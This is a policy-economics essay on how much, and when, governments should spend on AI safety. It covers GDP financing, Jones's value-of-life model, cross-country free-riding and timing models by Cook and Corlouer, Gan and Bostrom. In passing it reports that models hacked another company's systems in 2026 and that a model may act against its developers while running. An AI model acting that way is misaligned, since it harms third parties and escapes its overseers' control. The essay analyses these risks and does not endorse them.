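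Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection that the private AI build-out will average 3.63 percent of American GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. A public programme that spent 1 percent of GDP a year on the same things would raise demand for them by more than a quarter. If manufacturers could not increase supply, the government would get chips only by outbidding other buyers. If a $20 billion order pushed prices up by 10 percent, it would buy what $18.2 billion had bought before, and universities and safety researchers would also pay more.

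Evidence on how data centres affect electricity prices is mixed. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) finds that they raise local house prices and, after a delay, electricity prices. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites a study in which data centres slightly lowered average American electricity rates between 2015 and 2024, because their steady demand spread the grid's fixed costs over more sales. These findings can both hold, because a data centre lowers other customers' bills when the grid has room for it and raises them when the utility has to build new plants and lines. The location of a public computing centre may therefore matter as much as its size.

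National statistics will not quickly show whether the total is too high. *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the New York Federal Reserve's Liberty Street Economics blog, warns that an overheating economy and one whose capacity is growing can look identical in the data for years. Chip prices, waiting times for grid connections and testers' salaries would give a ministry an earlier warning.

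The limit can also change. In Furman's model, if the data-centre boom and its stock-market gains disappeared, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the following year. A public programme would then compete with fewer private buyers, and the economy could support a larger one.

### One percent of GDP for three years or twenty

The table is for a programme that costs 1 percent of GDP a year. This is about $333 billion in the United States, and close to the minimum that the economist Charles Jones has defended for reducing catastrophic risk from AI. The government collects and spends 25 percent of GDP before the programme starts. Interest rates exceed economic growth by one percentage point, so existing debt grows by 1 percent a year relative to GDP unless the government pays some of it off. The table leaves out any effect of the programme on growth.

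| How the government pays | Three years | Twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | Debt rises by 3% of GDP; holding it there costs 0.03% of GDP a year | Debt rises by 22% of GDP; holding it there costs 0.22% of GDP a year |
| Taxes | Revenue is 4% higher for three years | Revenue is 4% higher for twenty years |
| Cuts | Other spending is 4% lower for three years | Other spending is 4% lower for twenty years |

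Almost any rich country could borrow for the three-year programme, but borrowing for twenty years is risky because the cost depends on interest rates. If rates exceed growth by three percentage points instead of one, debt rises by 27 percent of GDP over that period, and keeping it at that level costs 0.8 percent of GDP a year, almost as much as the programme.

Taxes prevent this but could shrink the economy if the money is spent on imported chips. The tax takes $333 billion a year from households and firms, and with an import share of 75 percent, the programme returns only about $83 billion to domestic suppliers. Spending cuts have a similar effect on demand, and they rarely fall evenly. If the government protects pensions, health care and other programmes worth 15 percent of GDP, it has to cut everything else by a tenth, which might include the university research its AI programme depends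 on.

A government that doesn't know how long the programme will last can combine taxes and debt. Suppose the programme costs 1 percent of GDP a year, and the government thinks it is equally likely to last three years or twenty and wants to finish paying within twenty years. Ignoring interest, the expected cost is 11.5 percent of one year's GDP, so the government raises taxes by 0.575 percent of GDP and borrows the rest. If the programme ends after three years, the tax can fall to 0.075 percent. If it continues, the tax has to rise to 1.075 percent. The two rates average 0.575 percent, which is what Barro means by keeping the expected tax rate constant. If the government thinks the long programme has a 30 percent chance, it starts with a tax of about 0.4 percent.

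The plan works only if the legislature changes the tax in year 3. The Kiel Institute's *Rearming for deterrence and war* (2025), which covers 20 countries over 150 years, finds that governments seldom fully repeal the taxes they introduce for rearmament. The legislature could reduce that risk by giving the tax an expiry date, so that keeping it requires a new vote.

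## Deciding how much to spend on safety

Once a ministry knows how much total AI spending the economy can support, it has to decide how much of that should go to safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the value people place on their own lives and arrives at a figure far larger than the current British or American safety budget.

### The rough calculation

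American agencies judge safety rules by the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people would pay to avoid small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that researchers estimate this value by asking people what they would pay or by observing their behavior, such as the extra wages workers demand for dangerous jobs.

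Jones values a statistical life at $10 million, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year of American GDP per head (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, it is $5,000 a year, or between 5 and 6 percent of GDP per head. This is the most people would pay to remove the whole risk, so a programme that removes only part of it is worth less.

The $10 million is on the low side for the United States, where the Department of Transportation now uses $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. But in January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the health gains from air-pollution limits. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the agency thought the old figures suggested more certainty than the evidence supported.

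### Jones's model

The model follows a typical person through one period of *T* years, at the end of which AI either kills everyone or does not. The person divides income *y* between consumption *c* and safety spending *x*, choosing *x* to maximise:

*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) *βV*, where *c* + *x* = *y*

Here *u*(*c*) is the utility, or satisfaction, from consuming *c* during the period. The chance of extinction is *δ*(*x*), which falls as spending rises, so 1 − *δ*(*x*) is the chance of survival. *V* is the utility of the rest of the person's life, and *β* reduces it because it comes later. The best level of spending satisfies:

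*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) *βV*

The left side is the utility the person gives up by consuming one dollar less. On the right, −*δ*′(*x*) is the fall in risk that one more dollar of safety spending buys, and *βV* is the value of survival. The person should spend more on safety if the right side is larger than the left, and less if it is smaller.

Jones rewrites the condition in terms of *s*, the share of income that goes to safety:

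*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ*(*x*) × *βV*/(*u*′(*c*)*c*)

The elasticity *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The last term is the value of remaining life divided by yearly consumption, which is about 180 if a life is valued at $10 million and consumption per person is $56,000. If *η* is 0.01, which Jones considers a cautious guess, and the risk is 1 percent, the right side is 1.8 percent.

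A fuller answer needs a curve that links spending to risk:

*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀*e*^(−*αNx*)

The risk without any spending is *δ*₀, and *φ* is the share of it that spending could ever remove. *N* is the number of people paying, and *α* measures how quickly the removable risk falls as they spend more. Jones sets *α* using *ξ*, the share of the removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate.

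In the baseline, *δ*₀ is 1 percent, *φ* and *ξ* are both one half, and *T* is ten years. Spending an entire year's GDP would therefore cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. Jones discounts the future by about 1 percent a year and gives no weight to future generations. Under the utility function, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to a person who consumes half as much, which limits how much anyone would sacrifice.

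| Scenario | Best safety spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
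| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

As safety spending becomes more effective, the best share to spend on it can rise or fall. The share rises from 7.2 to 15.8 percent as effectiveness, *ξ*, goes from 20 to 50 percent. It then falls to 12.5 percent when *ξ* reaches 80 percent, because a smaller sum then achieves most of the benefit.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew the uncertain inputs at random, with the risk anywhere from 0 to 2 percent. The average best share was 8.1 percent of GDP, and spending at least 1 percent was justified in 65 percent of runs. In 33 percent of runs the best amount was zero. Those runs combined a low risk with spending that did little to reduce it. In the baseline case, the best amount falls to zero if the risk is only 0.1 percent, or if either *φ* or *ξ* is a fifth of its assumed value. When the risk could be as high as 10 percent, the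 average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP, and the best amount was zero in 13 percent of runs.

### A mismatch of units

The baseline result conflicts with the rough calculation. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs each person about $134,000 but lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, a reduction worth about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 working paper. Jones counts income and safety spending over the whole ten-year period but measures the value of life in single years of consumption, so a sacrifice that lasts ten years counts as if it lasted one. Using the same units for both is equivalent to dividing the value of life by ten. The best spending is then zero in every row of the table except the last, where it is 4.9 percent. In a rough recalculation of the simulations, the best spending is above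 zero in only about 15 percent of runs, or about half if the risk could be as high as 10 percent.

The corrected model still supports very large budgets if the risk is higher. With the other baseline values unchanged, the best amount to spend each year is 1 percent of GDP for a risk of about 2.6 percent, and 8.3 percent of GDP for a risk of 5 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median risk estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. The claim that spending 1 percent of GDP is justified "in most cases" therefore depends on accepting estimates like these, and does not hold for the baseline risk of 1 percent.

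A country may still have reason to keep its testing institute even if optimal spending in this model is zero. Jones's curve describes the effect of spending trillions of dollars, on the assumption that the first billion is hardly more effective than the hundredth. A few testers who find a dangerous flaw before an AI model's release could reduce the risk far more per dollar than the curve implies. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls it "straightforward" to justify spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, or $100 billion. Over ten years, that would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 0.03 percentage points.

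### The Covid comparison

Jones supports the large figures by pointing to the pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. If people accepted that loss, they might accept a similar one to avoid a larger risk from AI.

The sacrifice was short, however. Four percent of one year's GDP, spread over a decade, is 0.4 percent a year. Scaling that from a 0.3 percent risk to a 1 percent risk gives about 1.3 percent a year, close to Jones's minimum but far below the baseline. Jones also concedes that nobody has shown 4 percent to be the right amount. Much of the loss came from frightened people staying at home, so it is weak evidence of what a legislature would vote to spend against a danger nobody has seen.

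Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, adds that people who stayed at home protected themselves in particular, and governments could give vaccines to their own citizens first. A country that makes AI safer protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing. Chevalier thinks asteroid defence is a closer comparison. The United States has spent perhaps $3 billion on it, which, given the reduction in risk, implies a value of only about $750,000 per American life. That figure relies on a guess that the programme halved the risk, but even a large error would leave it well below $10 million.

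The low figure may mean that people care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, or that they struggle to judge tiny probabilities. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models another explanation, in which the prospect of extinction makes people more impatient, so a greater threat gives them less reason to invest in preventing it. These explanations help predict what voters will support, but they do not show that a ministry should place a lower value on its citizens' lives when the threat is AI than when it is a dangerous road.

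### Catastrophes in ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion without modeling a whole lifetime. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They use published estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate that an American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

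They then judge that a set of programmes costing less than $400 billion over ten years would reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest figure in the Transportation Department's range at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 percent for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, which still exceeds the cost. About 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the argument does not depend on concern for future generations.

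Most of the money in this plan would go to biological defence, including vaccines and a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion over the decade, or $1 billion a year. That is a hundred times the budget of the American testing centre but only 0.003 percent of GDP. On the same assumptions, this spending would pay for itself if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by one chance in 65,000.

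The argument therefore strongly supports a budget of this size but is little help in judging one of $333 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley support their estimate of a 0.1-point reduction with a thought experiment, which readers have no data to check. They imagine 1,000 worlds that fit present evidence and judge that the programmes would prevent a catastrophe in at least one.

### A third of the research budget

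Another approach is to set safety spending as a share of AI research budgets. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety.

A third of the $3.1 billion that the United States once requested for AI research is about $1 billion, close to Shulman and Thornley's figure. In Britain, a third of total AI spending, guessed at £500 million to £900 million, would be £170 million to £300 million. Some existing work would count towards that third, because the proposal covers reliability, bias and defences against misuse as well as control of advanced systems.

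A fixed share is easy to explain, and it makes safety spending rise automatically with capability spending. But the proposal does not base its one-third share on any estimate of risk. A country that funds little AI research would have to spend little on safety, even though its citizens face the same danger as everyone else. A ministry could also meet the target by relabelling existing projects as safety work. The share is more useful as a check on a government that is expanding capability research quickly than as a way to set a budget from scratch.

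### What a dollar of safety buys

All these figures depend on how much risk each dollar of safety spending removes, and nobody has measured that. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* illustrates how much this can matter with a scenario in which a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under a ceiling and to delay AI development by no more than a year. Meeting the ceiling takes at least 17 months of work with all of a developer's computing power, and the deadline allows 30 months. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

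A ministry can respond by calculating the smallest reduction in risk that would justify a programme, then asking whether the programme could plausibly achieve it. This helps rule out expensive plans but is less useful for approving cheap ones, since nobody can test a claim that a programme reduces the risk by one chance in 65,000. A programme could even increase the risk, because some safety research also makes AI more capable. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) also points out that work like Jones's takes for granted that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people.

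Setting an upper limit on spending requires less knowledge. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes Gordon and Loeb's 2002 proof that, under broad assumptions, the best level of spending on information security never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss. The same rule applies to the curve in Jones's model. If the risk is 1 percent and half of it can be removed, the limit is about 2.2 percent of GDP a year for ten years, however effective the spending is.

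### How quickly the field can grow

Even a justified sum may be impossible to spend well. One percent of British GDP is about £30 billion, 500 times the yearly budget of the AI Security Institute. If the institute doubled in size every year, it would take nine years to reach that budget, and half its staff would be new each year.

A government can increase spending faster on things other than researchers, such as computing power or protective programmes like vaccine development, which already have suppliers. Bengio and colleagues suggest prizes and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product that does not exist yet. Both pay out only if someone succeeds, so the ministry does not have to find good projects first. Jones also raises the possibility of slowing AI down or favouring narrow systems, such as those for medical research. The cost would be lost output,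 as it was during Covid, and a shortage of researchers would not limit this kind of spending.

These replies weaken the objection without removing it. Some safety problems may need new ideas, which more computing power will not necessarily produce. A ministry should probably treat 1 percent of GDP as an estimate of what safety might be worth, and base its first budgets on the people and projects it can find.

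### Firms or the state

AI developers create the danger and earn the profits, which is a good reason to make them pay for safety. They are likely to spend too little on it if left alone. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each company reasons that its rivals will race whatever it does, so it may as well race too. He suggests taxing the chips used for AI and spending the revenue on safety research.

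A 5 percent levy on America's $840 billion a year of data-centre spending would raise up to $42 billion, or 0.13 percent of GDP, if companies kept spending as much. A country with few data centres would raise little from such a levy and might drive those data centres abroad.

A government could instead require companies to do safety research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that companies devote a minimum share of their computing power to it, starting at about 5 percent and rising to perhaps 25 percent. They would have to publish the code and results, so a company that disguised capability research as safety work would be helping its competitors. The group admits that the publication requirement may lead companies to keep their most advanced systems out of the experiments, which would make the research less relevant.

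Within each company, the burden of safety spending also falls on either customers or capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* compares the two as sources of computing power. In its main scenario, taking computing power from customers does less harm, because slower research delays better services for everyone. When research uses more than 64 percent of the computing power, taking it from research does less harm. According to one leading developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers, so that company should probably take computing power from capability research first.

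Companies are best placed to pay for making their own models safe, but they have much less reason to fund research that helps rivals. The public also has little reason to trust tests that a company controls. The state should therefore pay for independent testing, open research and protection against attacks, using a levy if it can collect one.

### When one country pays and all benefit

Chevalier notes that the United States and Europe pay for almost all asteroid defence while other countries spend almost nothing. The imbalance could be worse for AI, because a country that holds back its own developers may encourage others to take more risks.

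Shulman and Thornley count only American lives, and the benefits still exceed the costs, so the United States gains even if no other country contributes. This argument fails for more expensive measures. A $1 trillion programme that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would cost more than it was worth to the United States, but a group of countries that shared the cost would gain.

Whether rivals cooperate may depend on how dangerous they think AI is. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that share the risk of a disaster. When the risk is low, both race. When it is intermediate, they may race or hold back, and when it is high enough, only holding back is stable. Restraint is harder to sustain when the firms can hide their progress from each other. If governments behave the same way, spending money to check what rivals are doing could make their safety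 spending less one-sided.

### A country of 50 million people

Free-riding matters most to a country that cannot change the outcome much. In a hypothetical example, a country has 50 million people. The example uses $5 million as the value of a life because Chevalier reports that European estimates are about half the American ones. If the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years is 1 percent, the country's expected loss is $2.5 trillion, which equals its annual GDP.

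Suppose safety work around the world could remove half the risk, and this country's work can affect 1 percent of that half. The most it can save its own citizens, *B*, is then $12.5 billion. Suppose also that spending *h* = $2 billion over the decade achieves half of this, another $2 billion achieves half of the remainder, and so on. Ignoring discounting, the best total is:

(*h*/ln 2) × ln(*B* ln 2/*h*)

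The best total is zero if *B* is less than about 1.44 times *h*. Here the best total is $4.2 billion, or $423 million a year, which is 0.017 percent of GDP. The total is 34 percent of *B*, within Gordon and Loeb's limit. The table shows the results of changing one input at a time.

| Input | Low value | Best yearly spending | High value | Best yearly spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk over ten years | 0.5% | $223m | 5% | $887m |
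| Country's share of influence | 0.1% | $0 | 10% | $1,087m |
| Effectiveness (cost of each halving) | $20bn | $0 | $200m | $109m |

The best budget depends most on influence. Risk and influence enter the formula in the same way, so a tenfold change in either has the same effect, but the plausible range for influence is wider. A country whose researchers repeat work done elsewhere may have almost no influence, while one whose institute tests the leading models before release could have a great deal. Effectiveness works as it does in Jones's model, with the best budget falling if safety work is either very expensive or very cheap. If a life is valued at $750,000, the figure implied by asteroid defence, the country should spend nothing.

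None of these cases comes near 1 percent of GDP, which would be $25 billion a year. If the risk is 1 percent, a budget of that size makes sense under Gordon and Loeb's rule only if the country's own work could remove at least 27 percent of the world's risk. If the risk is 5 percent, that threshold falls to about 5 percent. Meeting it is perhaps plausible for the United States, where several leading developers are based, but for few other countries.

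If ten such countries jointly funded one programme with the same 1 percent influence, it would protect ten times as many of their citizens. The best total budget would rise to $1.09 billion a year, but each country would pay only $109 million, about a quarter of what it should spend alone. A mid-sized country can also try to raise its influence directly, for example by negotiating access to models before their release. That may cost little, and without it a larger research budget could achieve almost nothing.

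## Deciding when to spend on safety

Early safety research protects against dangers that come soon, while later research can use stronger AI models and is less likely to go out of date. A ministry with $1 billion to spend on safety over ten years has to divide it between early and late work before it knows which advantage will matter more.

### Early and late dangers

Much of the early thinking on this question came from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in 2024. The philosopher Toby Ord asked which work on existential risks (roughly, threats to humanity's survival) should come first. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, writes that Ord's arguments mostly favour recruiting people and choosing a direction early, and working directly on the problem later. One person who persuades ten others to enter the field may contribute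 more than one who starts research alone. People who work on a threat shortly before it arrives also know better what it will require.

Cotton-Barratt added an argument for direct work now. If AI comes soon, only today's researchers can prepare for it, but if it comes in fifty years, many others will have worked on the problem, so an extra year of research today makes less difference. Cotton-Barratt assumed that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the work done. Under this assumption, adding one researcher-year to ten raises that chance as much as adding ten to a hundred.

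The comparison between work for a soon danger (*S*, within 20 years) and a later one (*L*, 20 to 70 years away) becomes:

value of *S* / value of *L* = *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) × *n*(*S*)/*n*(*L*) × *r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*)

Here *p* is the chance of facing each danger, *n* is how relevant today's work will be to it, and *r* is the total work it will receive. Researchers at the institute gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the three ratios. Their product is 3.3, so by these estimates an extra researcher did about three times as much good working on the nearer danger, even though it was much less likely.

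In a second model, work attracts more work, so a field 1 percent larger today stays 1 percent larger. The total work still to come then no longer affects the ratio, which depends on the chance of each danger and the work already done on it. The median estimates give 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which favours the later danger by 1.5 to 1. Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The estimates were also rough, as only five people estimated the ratio of total work and their answers ran from 1.4 to 30.

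The argument has changed less than the forecasts. The equal mixture of constant-hazard forecasts gives a 70 percent chance of arrival within 20 years, so *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) is now at least 2.3. With the other estimates unchanged, the models give ratios of 35 to 1 and 7 to 1 in favour of the soon danger. These ratios are probably too high because other researchers have presumably also moved towards early dangers, but that shift would have to be very large to reverse the result.

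### A schedule for philanthropists

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) model a yearly spending plan for a single funder who controls all the philanthropic money for AI safety and wants to maximize the chance that AGI goes well.

The model tracks three stocks: money, research and influence. Money grows until the funder spends it on research or influence. Research covers technical knowledge, skilled people and safe AI models. Influence is the funder's control over how others develop AI, through personal contacts or policy. Both kinds of spending have steeply diminishing returns, so doubling a year's research spending speeds up the growth of research by only 23 percent. Influence fades with a half-life of 2.8 years. Research and influence determine how prepared the funder is.

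The user enters two points on a timeline, such as a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2030 and 50 percent by 2040, and the program fits a curve through them. It then searches for the schedule that maximises:

*U* = ∫ *Q*(*t*) *p*(*t*) *e*^(−*dt*) d*t*

*p*(*t*) is the chance that AGI arrives at time *t*, and *Q*(*t*) is the chance that it goes well given the preparation done by then. The discount rate *d*, set at 2 percent a year, accounts for the risk of other catastrophes that would make the work useless. *Q* follows an S-shaped curve, so a little preparation achieves almost nothing, a moderate amount helps a great deal, and further preparation adds little.

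Cook and Corlouer concluded that AI safety funders, who were spending at most 3 percent of their capital each year, should spend between 5 and 35 percent. The highest rate was for a median AGI arrival date of 2030 and a hard safety problem. A 2040 median and medium difficulty gave about 12 percent. A 2050 median and a hard problem gave the lowest rate, because funders did better to save until they could afford to reach the level of spending where extra money makes the most difference.

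These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The model needs about 40 inputs, and Cook admitted thinking about some of them for only five minutes. The starting sum, at least $4 billion, was a share of an estimated $32 billion held by sympathetic donors. Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune made up more than half of the $32 billion, and his company FTX collapsed within three weeks of publication. Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was how poorly it treated research funded by others, which would include all government-funded research.

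Another objection is that under such a schedule, spending peaks after the date when AGI is most likely to arrive. The model fits a log-normal curve to arrival dates, with a 25 percent chance by 2030 and 50 percent by 2040. This curve has a long tail of late dates and peaks around 2026. The model also assumes that the funder's money grows by 20 percent a year at first, slowing to 8.5 percent over ten years. If the slowdown is steady, a funder that spends 12 percent of its money each year will keep getting richer until about 2029. Its yearly spending in dollars therefore peaks about three years after the most likely arrival date.

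That is less foolish than it sounds, because only a tenth of the probability lies before the curve's peak. A funder who aimed everything at 2026 would neglect the other nine-tenths. The objection is much stronger against a plan that does almost nothing early. One calculation in the discussion under *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats researchers' time as the resource being invested. If recruitment returns 20 percent a year and the median date for AGI is 2050, the best plan under this calculation is to only recruit until 2050 and then begin research. A community that followed this plan would have an even chance of facing AGI before it had done any research.

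The post's main model gives much lower spending rates than Cook and Corlouer's, at most 3 percent of capital a year for a median AGI date of 2050 and 5 percent if the median is a decade away. Much of the difference seems to arise because the post's model assigns value to money left over after AGI arrives. In an earlier draft, where leftover money had no value, spending was a much larger share of capital each decade. Two funders with the same timeline can therefore favor different spending rates if one has other things to pay for afterwards, as every government does.

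### When the spender can tax and borrow

A government has no fixed stock of capital, so "5 to 35 percent a year" does not directly apply to it. It also gains much less by waiting than a foundation can. A foundation whose money grows by 20 percent a year can turn $100 million into $249 million in five years. A government that delays $100 million of spending mostly saves interest on its debt, so at 4 percent interest the delayed money is worth $122 million after five years.

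A government that spends early can still spend more later, because it can borrow or raise taxes if the danger grows. At the scale of most safety budgets, trained people are scarcer than money, which strengthens the case for starting work that takes a long time now instead of saving.

Cook and Corlouer's model allows for a "fire alarm," a short period in which everyone knows that AGI is close. If a funder could spend 20 percent of its money in the final year, its score in the model rose by 56 percent. A government could borrow far more than that, but it would need legislators who vote quickly and researchers who can use the money. Saving for later is also difficult, because legislatures usually grant money a year at a time and take back what departments do not spend. Money that a ministry sets aside for safety in 2031 may therefore be spent on something else.

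Governments can also change the timeline by regulating developers. Cook and Corlouer left this out because they thought philanthropists had little power to delay AGI, especially if it was close.

### Safety knowledge as a stock

Two papers from November 2026 by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, study timing over a much shorter period. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* model the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, which takes 18 months at full speed. In both models, a developer divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, among customers, capability research and safety research.

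Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, which reduces every later danger:

monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × pace) × *e*^(−*S*)

State hazard is the danger of running a model of a given ability. The longer its developers use the model, the more chances it has to act against them. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. *Pace* is how fast ability rises. A slower pace spreads the same steps over more months, so it adds state hazard and leaves the total step hazard unchanged. The hazard halves each time *S* rises by 0.69.

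The regulator in *Risk Ceilings* promises both a cap on monthly risk and a limit on delay. The cap is a hazard rate of 0.0492 per month, or about a 4.8 percent chance of catastrophe in any month. The limit on delay is 12 months for each milestone, because a rival would need about a year to catch up.

Without any safety knowledge, running the final model would carry a hazard about 57 times the cap. Reducing the hazard to the cap takes 5.8 halvings. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the developer puts all its computing power into safety research, so meeting the cap takes about 17 months. That fits within the 30 months available, 18 at full speed plus 12 of permitted delay.

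The sum is generous because it leaves no computing power for developing the final model. The paper therefore tests a rule called "learn-then-replay." The developer spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research that would have taken 50 percent of the total takes 12.5 percent, and the rest can go to safety.

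With safety research equally productive in both cases, this rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent at full speed to 2 percent. The chance is 8 percent if safety research is only 69 percent as productive as in the main scenario, the lowest level at which the rule meets both guarantees. Under the rule, customers get nothing for 30 months, which reduces the services they receive over five years by 13 percent.

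The cap alone guarantees much less protection than these results suggest. A developer that stayed exactly at the cap for all 30 months would face a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. Most of the protection comes from the early research that the cap makes necessary.

*Frontier Compute* replaces the cap with a limit on how much service customers may lose. Its plan to start with a large safety share and then taper it lowers the risk from 75 to 51 percent, while a constant share lowers it to 58 percent. Under either plan, customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. In the tapering plan, safety research has returned to its usual 5 percent of computing power by the midpoint of the ability scale.

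Older economic models of growth and catastrophic risk favour shifting resources towards safety later, because people care less about an extra dollar of consumption as they grow richer. *Frontier Compute* gives lost services the same weight at every date, which removes that effect. A national budget trades safety off against everything else people want, so it may be closer to the older models.

### What a ministry can take from the two papers

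The percentages come from a model whose inputs are judgments. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the year's lead over a rival come from an example by the AI Futures Project. That example also includes a guess that a strict safety regime would cut the risk to 40 percent. Gan treats the regime as a year's pause and uses the guess to set the productivity of safety research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the schedule that gave a 51 percent chance gives 14 percent. Both papers assume that the danger ends after the 18 months. In a test where it continued, a rule that kept shares constant left a 99 percent chance of catastrophe.

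The papers are about allocating a developer's computing power, which can be redirected faster than a state budget. A developer can move chips from customers to safety research almost at once, while a ministry needs years to train testers and build secure sites. To concentrate on safety in the first year of an 18-month sprint, a ministry would therefore have to start this training and building long before the sprint.

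One result in *Risk Ceilings* applies directly to public spending. Under the rule that keeps both promises, customers lose 13 percent of five years' services if the regulator has to allow for productivity as low as 69 percent of the main scenario. If the regulator can rule out productivity below the main scenario, it can use a different rule under which they lose 4.1 percent. Experiments that measure how much safety research reduces risk, and how much of it still works on stronger models, could save far more than they cost, but only if the results come before the regulator has to choose its rule.

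### Moving fast and pausing late

Others would save most of the delay for the end of development. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a safe superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, so more people would die during a delay even if it made AI safer.

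In the simplest version, the best delay in years is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

*p*₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one. Bostrom sets these at 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400. If the risk today is 20 percent and research reduces it by 10 percent a year, the best delay under the formula is eight months. At 30 percent a year, waiting reduces the risk more, and the best delay rises to just over three years. At 90 percent, 15 months is enough. If research reduces the risk by only 1 percent a year, the best delay is zero.

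Bostrom's fuller model lets the pace of safety research change over time. Researchers can study only weaker systems until AGI exists, when they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom assumes that safety progress is then very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about a year, and slower as the easier problems run out. In this model, the best plan is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth": reach AGI quickly, then pause for months or a few years before releasing it.

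Pausing earlier could do harm in several ways. If nothing bad happens, people may refuse to pause again when it matters. AI development may move to less careful countries. Hardware may accumulate in the meantime and cause a sudden jump in AI capability when the pause ends.

Bostrom's argument covers only people who are alive now. A ministry that gives weight to future generations would accept longer delays, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing, while a delay would do them little harm. Bostrom's rates of safety progress, like Gan's, are assumptions.

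The two differ most on whether a developer can safely study a finished system. In Bostrom's models, AI does its damage at launch, so a pause just before launch is an ideal time for safety work. In *Risk Ceilings*, a powerful model is dangerous while its developer runs it, and at full speed, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. After about month 16, another month of waiting adds more risk than that month's research removes. In 2026, OpenAI paused some training after its models had hacked another company's systems, which suggests that models can do harm before release. A late pause will probably work only if the developer can contain the system, and researchers have to develop containment beforehand.

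*Existential Risk and Growth* (2026), by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, gives a different reason for speed. As *Frontier Compute* describes it, faster technological development can lower total risk when standing still is also dangerous. Suppose a dangerous stage of technology carries a hazard of 0.01 a month, plus a total of 0.10 for the steps needed to pass through it. The chance of disaster is 20 percent if this takes 12 months and 29 percent if it takes 24.

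Slowing AI down can backfire if nobody uses the extra time well. When Gan assumes that safety research achieves nothing, a rule that delays the final system by a year raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. The result could reverse if moving faster makes each step more dangerous, for instance because developers skip tests. A ministry should not pay to slow AI down unless it also funds safety research that works.

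### Waiting for AI to do the research

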